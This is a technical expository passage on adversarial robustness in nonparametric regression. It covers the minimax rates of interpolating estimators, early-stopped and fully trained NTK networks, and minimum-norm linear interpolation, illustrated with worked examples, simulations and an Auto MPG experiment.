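A calculation suggests that adversarial training at the attacker's radius r may not recover the true regression function f*, even with unlimited data. In that case, the training minimises the output-aware risk P_r. Let X be uniform on [0,1], let f*(x) = x, and let the noise be +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. Consider functions that equal f* in the middle of the interval but are constant within a distance w of each end. Compared with f*, such a function gives the attacker no variation to exploit near the ends, which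 lowers P_r by about 0.8rw, but its inaccuracy there raises P_r by 2w³/3. Among these functions, P_r is lowest when w = √(0.4r).

At r = 0.001, this gives w = 0.02 and a standard risk of 0.0000053, while the true function's adversarial risk is at most r² = 0.000001. As r shrinks, the flattened function's standard risk falls like r^(3/2), more slowly than the r² in the minimax rate, so the ratio of that risk to r² grows without limit. A smaller training radius would reduce the flattening.

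The answer may also depend on which functions the training method can fit. If the fit in this example must be a straight line, minimising P_r gives a slope of about 1 − 2.4r and a standard risk of about 0.48r², which is compatible with the minimax rate.

Neural networks can attain the minimax rate without adversarial training in one idealised setting. When a network is very wide, training changes its internal features so little that it behaves like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Hou and colleagues show that the functions associated with this kernel form a Sobolev space of smoothness (d+1)/2. They then show that the R_r of a wide network trained on clean data, using squared error and gradient descent with very small steps, attains the minimax rate if f* has Sobolev smoothness s > d/2 and training stops at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)).

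The stopping time depends on s but not on r, so the same network is rate-optimal against attacks of every size. Stopping early, like the penalty in kernel ridge regression, keeps the fitted function smooth enough that its predictions change little within a ball. The guarantee applies to networks whose training stops at about this time, before they start to fit the noise in the training responses.

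## Interpolating estimators with low L2 risk and high adversarial risk

Many neural networks are trained well past the point where early stopping would halt them, until they reproduce the training responses almost exactly, including the noise. Peng and Yang call an estimator δ-interpolating if |f̂(X_i) − Y_i| ≤ δ at every training point. When δ = 0, the estimator passes through every response. A δ-interpolating estimator can still converge at the best possible L2 rate, but its adversarial risk can be high even when the attack is very small.

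### Fitting the noise without raising the L2 risk

The simplest construction starts with a good estimator and changes its value to Y_i at each training input X_i. If the inputs have a density, a new input coincides with a training input with probability zero, so R_0 stays the same. The resulting estimator has isolated spikes whose heights depend on the noise.

A weighted average can do almost the same thing without isolated jumps. Let

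f̂(x) = Σ_i Y_i K((X_i − x)/h) / Σ_i K((X_i − x)/h),

where K(u) = ‖u‖^(−a) for ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise. As x approaches X_i, the weight on Y_i grows without limit, so the prediction tends to Y_i. *Deep learning* (2021) describes the result as a smooth estimate with small "spikes" added at the data points.

These spikes can be extremely narrow. Suppose there is one input variable, a = 0.2, and 20 other training points are spread evenly over the window around x. Their weights add up to about 25, so Y_i receives half of the total weight only when x is within about h/10,000,000 of X_i.

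The singular weights also add little variance when a is small. In large samples with one input variable, the variance of this average is (1 − a)²/(1 − 2a) times that of a plain average over the same window, which is 7% higher at a = 0.2 and 80% higher at a = 0.4. With d inputs, the increase is finite as long as a is below d/2, because the integral of K² is then finite.

Shepard used singular weights for interpolation in 1968, and a 1998 result showed that the weights ‖u‖^(−d) give a consistent estimator. But the bandwidth h cancels out of the formula with those weights, so adjusting it cannot balance bias against variance. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018) used a weaker singularity and proved that an interpolating estimator can attain the minimax L2 rate. *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression* extended the result from low smoothness to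 every smoothness β > 0 by fitting local polynomials with singular weights, and then to unknown β by combining several such fits.

Requiring an exact fit therefore does not worsen the minimax L2 rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)). *Fit without fear* (2021) points out, however, that an interpolating predictor is far from optimal at most of the training points, because it reproduces their noise. Those errors do not affect R_0, but an attacker can exploit them by moving a new input to a training point.

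### A training point inside the ball

Suppose flats of a certain size have a mean price of 300 thousand euros, but one flat in the training data sold for 330 thousand. An interpolating model predicts 330 at that flat's exact recorded area and may predict about 300 at slightly smaller or larger areas. A seller with a flat of almost the same size can misreport its area slightly and obtain a prediction of 330, which gives a squared error of 30² = 900.

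To turn this into a bound, let f* be zero everywhere, so that each training response is pure noise, Y_i = ξ_i. If X_i lies in B(x, r), the attacker can move x to X_i, where the prediction is within δ of ξ_i. The absolute error there is at least |ξ_i| − δ. Write (u)_+ for the larger of u and 0. The average worst squared error is then at least a constant times

N = ∫ over [0,1]^d of E[ max over i with X_i in B(x, r) of (|ξ_i| − δ)_+² ] dx,

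where the maximum is 0 if the ball contains no training point. Peng and Yang combine this bound with the unrestricted minimax rate and prove that

inf over δ-interpolating f̂ of sup over f* in H(β, L) of R_r ≍ r^(2 min(1,β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + N.

The extra term N comes from fitting the noise. The theorem concerns the worst function in a Hölder class, but N does not require an unusual f*, since the proof uses the zero function. The lower bound assumes normal noise.

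For the upper bound, Peng and Yang start from an estimator with low localized sup-norm risk, such as the piecewise local polynomial estimator. At each X_i, they move its prediction towards Y_i just far enough to be within δ of it. Under attack, the new estimator's error is at most the original estimator's error plus the largest move at any X_i the attacker can reach. Each move is at most (|ξ_i| − δ)_+ plus the original estimator's error at X_i, so the total matches the lower bound.

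The lower bound on adversarial risk holds for every δ-interpolating estimator, so smoothing the spikes does not avoid it. Continuous estimators can match the bound if they return to the original estimate within a short enough distance of each training point. With one input and β = 1, a distance of order n^(−5/3) is short enough. At n = 1,000 this is 0.00001, while neighbouring training inputs are typically about 0.001 apart.

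### How small an attack is enough

A ball of radius r contains on the order of n·r^d training points on average. Suppose δ is at most a fixed multiple of the noise standard deviation σ. If n·r^d tends to zero, most balls contain no training point and the rest contribute squared errors of order σ², so N is of order n·r^d. Once n·r^d is of order 1, a fixed share of balls contain a training point, and the risk no longer converges to zero.

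For example, with 1,000 training inputs distributed uniformly on [0,1], noise of variance 1 and an exact fit, about 2% of balls contain a training point at r = 10⁻⁵, so N is about 0.02. By comparison, the L2 rate for β = 1 is 0.01, and the ordinary attack term r² is 10⁻¹⁰.

The critical radius, at which the attack starts to dominate the minimax risk, can therefore be much smaller for interpolating estimators. With β = 2, n = 10,000 and constants ignored, the values are:

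| Inputs | Critical radius, any estimator | Critical radius, interpolating | Radius where convergence stops, interpolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.00000006 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

With more input variables, the training points are further apart, so a small ball is less likely to contain one. With ten input variables, the ordinary attack term reaches the L2 rate before N does.

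However, the constants can matter a great deal in high dimensions. With 10,000 uniformly distributed training inputs in ten dimensions, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.27 contains at most about 0.05 of them on average, whereas an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius contains about five. An interpolating estimator could therefore have low adversarial risk under the Euclidean norm and high adversarial risk under the ℓ∞ norm, although the theorem gives the same rate for both.

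### More data can increase the risk

At a fixed radius, collecting more data puts more training points in each ball. The attacker can then choose among more noise values, and the largest tends to be further from zero. Suppose an estimator equals f* = 0 everywhere except at the training inputs, where it fits the responses exactly. Let the inputs be uniform on [0,1], the noise standard normal and r = 0.01. Ignoring the edges of the interval, the expected largest squared noise in a ball gives:

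| Training points n | Average number in a ball | R_0 | R_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 4.9 |

This estimator already has the correct value everywhere else, so better estimation of f* would not improve it. Once n·r^d exceeds a large enough multiple of log n, the minimax risk for close-fitting estimators grows like log(n·r^d). Predicting zero for every input has bounded adversarial risk over the same class, so a close-fitting estimator eventually has higher adversarial risk than one that ignores the data.

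Peng and Yang call this effect the "curse of sample size". It may not appear at small sample sizes, because more data also reduces the ordinary estimation error. With one input, β = 1 and r = 0.0001, the sum n^(−2/3) + nr is lowest at about 200 observations, ignoring constants. Up to that point, more data reduces the estimation error by more than the extra spikes add to the adversarial risk.

### A looser fit

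A tolerance δ of order √log n, with a large enough constant, removes the extra adversarial risk. The largest of n normal noise values is typically about σ√(2 log n), which is 3.4σ for n = 300. When δ exceeds the largest noise value, f* itself is δ-interpolating, so requiring δ-interpolation excludes very little. The result therefore doesn't show that an estimator can follow noisy responses closely and remain robust.

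Smaller tolerances still worsen the convergence rate. If δ grows like (log n)^t with t < 1/2, the minimax risk falls more slowly than n^(−c) for every fixed c > 0 once r is at least of order n^(−1/d).

The theorem also applies to neural networks that fit the training data closely enough. If the mean squared training error is at most C²σ²/n for some constant C, no single residual can exceed Cσ, so the network is δ-interpolating with δ = Cσ. For C = 1 and n = 1,000, the training error must be at most a thousandth of the noise variance. Changing the architecture cannot remove the high adversarial risk as long as the network fits this closely.

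Adding parameters cannot remove it either. In a fixed dimension, neighbouring training inputs get closer as n grows while their noise values still differ by about σ, so any function that fits them exactly must become steeper. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an interpolating network needs many parameters to keep its Lipschitz constant bounded, but in this setting many parameters are not enough.

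### Simulations with one input

Peng and Yang compared interpolating and non-interpolating estimators on simulated data. The inputs were uniform on [−2, 2], the noise was normal with variance 0.5, and the training samples had 80, 150 or 300 points. They used three regression functions and repeated each experiment 100 times. In each repetition, they used a dense grid to find the largest squared error against f* in the interval around each of 100 test inputs.

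The baseline was a local polynomial estimator of degree 7. Two modified versions changed its values only at the training inputs, with tolerances of about 0.91 and 0.3 at n = 80. The noise standard deviation was 0.71, so only the smaller tolerance forced a close fit. The other interpolating methods were a local polynomial with singular weights, an estimator that predicts the response of the nearest training point, and a two-layer network that fits the data exactly with the smallest possible weights.

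For f*(x) = x³ − x and n = 80, the median losses, with standard errors in parentheses, were:

| Estimator | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 (0.021) | 0.158 (0.043) |
| Modified, tolerance 0.91 | 0.072 (0.021) | 0.203 (0.043) |
| Modified, tolerance 0.3 | 0.072 (0.021) | 0.489 (0.043) |
| Singular weights | 0.093 (0.010) | 0.827 (0.017) |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 (0.009) | 0.959 (0.014) |
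| Minimum-norm network | 0.823 (0.822) | 2.639 (2.155) |

The first three estimators are identical away from the training inputs, so the differences at r = 0.05 come entirely from fitting the noise. About 0.05 of each loss at that radius is the adversarial risk of f*, because f* is steep near the ends of the interval.

The increase for singular weights is about what the theory predicts. An interval of radius 0.05 contains two training points on average, as in the middle row of the sample-size table. Scaling that row's value to a noise variance of 0.5 gives an expected largest squared noise of 0.73. The median loss with singular weights also rose by 0.73, but the close agreement is partly luck, because the estimate is an average and leaves out the slope of f*.

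For f*(x) = x + cos(3x) at r = 0.1, the median loss of the local polynomial fell from 0.191 to 0.121 as n rose from 80 to 300, while that of the singular-weight estimator rose from 1.233 to 2.246. The average number of training points in an interval rose from 4 to 15.

These simulations use a single input variable, a setting where training points are close together and the theory predicts the most damage. The minimum-norm network's results vary too much for a precise comparison. Its standard risk is also already high, so it is not an example of harmless overfitting under R_0.

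### A network trained on car data

Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of 392 cars in the Auto MPG data set. They used 300 cars for training and 92 for testing, and repeated the random split 100 times. In one version the network had two inputs, weight and horsepower, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The attacker could change each input by up to 0.1.

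| Median test error | Epoch 30 | Epoch 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 0.595 (0.007) | 0.681 (0.253) |
| Under attack, r = 0.1 | 1.313 (0.010) | 3.042 (1.213) |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the standard error rose by 14% and the adversarial error more than doubled. The figures in parentheses give the uncertainty in the later values. The standard error rose by 0.086, much less than its final uncertainty of 0.253. The adversarial error rose by 1.729, only somewhat more than its final uncertainty of 1.213.

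The errors are measured against the observed fuel economy Y, so the adversarial error estimates the output-aware risk P_r, not R_r. Longer training changes the network in ways other than fitting the noise more closely, so the experiment does not show that interpolation caused the whole increase.

The median adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20, ten epochs before the median standard error reached its minimum. A network with all the available inputs had lower standard and adversarial errors, and the attack increased its error less when the training error was small. This fits the theory that training points are harder to reach in higher dimensions, but the extra inputs also carried useful information about fuel economy.

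### Very wide networks

Hou and colleagues prove a corresponding result for networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, which are so wide that they behave like kernel regression with a fixed kernel. The kernel K(x, z) is the inner product of the parameter gradients of the network's output at x and at z. It measures how much a training step that changes the prediction at z also changes the prediction at x.

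Write K also for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and Y for the vector of training responses. If the predictions start at zero, then after time t the predictions at the training inputs are

(I − e^(−tK/n))Y.

The network has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−tμ/n) of the component of the responses along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ. It learns smooth patterns early because they have large eigenvalues. Noise that differs sharply between close neighbours takes much longer to fit. Hou and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue is of the same order as the distance between the two closest training inputs.

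Early stopping uses this difference in speed. Stopping at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) attains the minimax rate for Sobolev smoothness s > d/2. If the noise is normal and n·r^d tends to infinity, R_r is at least a constant times σ² log(n·r^d) once training continues beyond time n^(1+6/d). This lower bound holds for every bounded f*, not just the worst function in a class.

With one input, s = 1 and n = 100, the stopping time is about 22 and the later threshold is 10^14, ignoring constants. The two theorems do not determine when, between these times, the network stops being rate-optimal.

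A fully trained NTK network can also have high standard risk, because its L2 error need not converge to zero in a fixed dimension. To separate the two risks, Hou and colleagues study a modified kernel from earlier work, which adds a narrow spike to the NTK:

K(x, z) + n^(−1/5) exp(−‖x − z‖/n^(−3/d)).

The interpolating estimator based on this kernel is consistent under R_0 for smooth functions that vanish near the edge of the domain. Under the same conditions as before, its adversarial risk still grows at least as fast as log(n·r^d) after long training.

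Hou and colleagues calculated the exact NTK predictions for simulated data with one and five inputs and for a diabetes data set with ten. In every case, the error first fell and then rose with training time. It rose drastically with one input but levelled off at a high value in the other two data sets. The curves had this shape even at r = 0, so some of the later rise was due to ordinary overfitting. A finite network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, also developed sharp peaks at noisy training points.

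These results concern a fixed number of inputs, and Hou and colleagues leave open what happens when a network learns new features during training.

### Minimum-norm linear interpolation

A linear function with more coefficients than observations can fit every response exactly, even though it can't have a separate spike at each training point. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) shows that the standard risk of the minimum-norm exact fit can tend to zero while its adversarial risk grows without limit.

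Suppose one input has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1, and a million other inputs each have variance one millionth and a true coefficient of 0. The inputs are independent and normal, the noise has variance 1, and there are 100 observations. For each observation, the million small inputs form a vector of length about 1, and the vectors for different observations are nearly orthogonal. The minimum-norm solution can therefore fit each noise value ξ_i almost separately, by adding about ξ_i times the corresponding vector to the small inputs' coefficients.

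The small inputs of a new observation are nearly orthogonal to all these additions, so the fitted noise adds only about 0.0001 to the standard risk R_0, which is about 0.01 and comes mostly from estimating the main coefficient. But the 100 additions give the coefficient vector a squared length of about 100. A Euclidean attack of radius 0.1, about 7% of a typical input's length, therefore raises the risk to about 1.2, compared with 0.01 for the true function under the same attack. With 1,000 observations, R_0 falls to about 0.002 and the adversarial risk rises to about 10.

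Hao and Zhang prove the general result under conditions that make the standard risk converge, provided the noise is not too small. Without noise, the minimum-norm solution is a projection of the true coefficients, so it cannot be longer than they are and this growth does not occur. Hao and Zhang obtain a similar result for two-layer networks in the NTK regime, but Hou and colleagues note that its assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

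Ridge regression can reduce the adversarial risk. In the example with 100 observations, a penalty of λ = 0.09 on the squared length of the coefficient vector lowers it from about 1.2 to 0.06, while R_0 rises from 0.010 to 0.017. Hao and Zhang show that under further conditions, whatever the penalty, either the adversarial risk diverges as n grows or the standard risk becomes arbitrarily large relative to that of the minimum-norm solution. In the second case, the standard risk may still tend to zero, but more slowly.

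Interpolation can also be a poor choice when there is no noise. Donhauser and colleagues study independent standard normal inputs when the number of coefficients d grows in proportion to n, allowing only perturbations that leave f* unchanged. Suppose d = 8n and the true coefficient vector has length 1. The minimum-norm solution keeps one eighth of that vector's squared length, so its standard risk is 0.875, compared with 1 for predicting zero. At r = 0.4, their formula gives the minimum-norm solution an adversarial risk of 1.09, while the risk of predicting zero is still 1.

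A ridge penalty helps in this setting because it shrinks the part of the estimate perpendicular to the true coefficients, which the attack exploits, faster than it increases the error along them. The damage here is much milder than in Hao and Zhang's result, and the standard risk is already high.

Fitting noisy data without harm is easier in classification than in regression, because a linear classifier fits a label whenever its output has the right sign. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy training labels and still have near-optimal standard and adversarial risk under moderate perturbations. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own result, because the classification result applies when the noise level is low.
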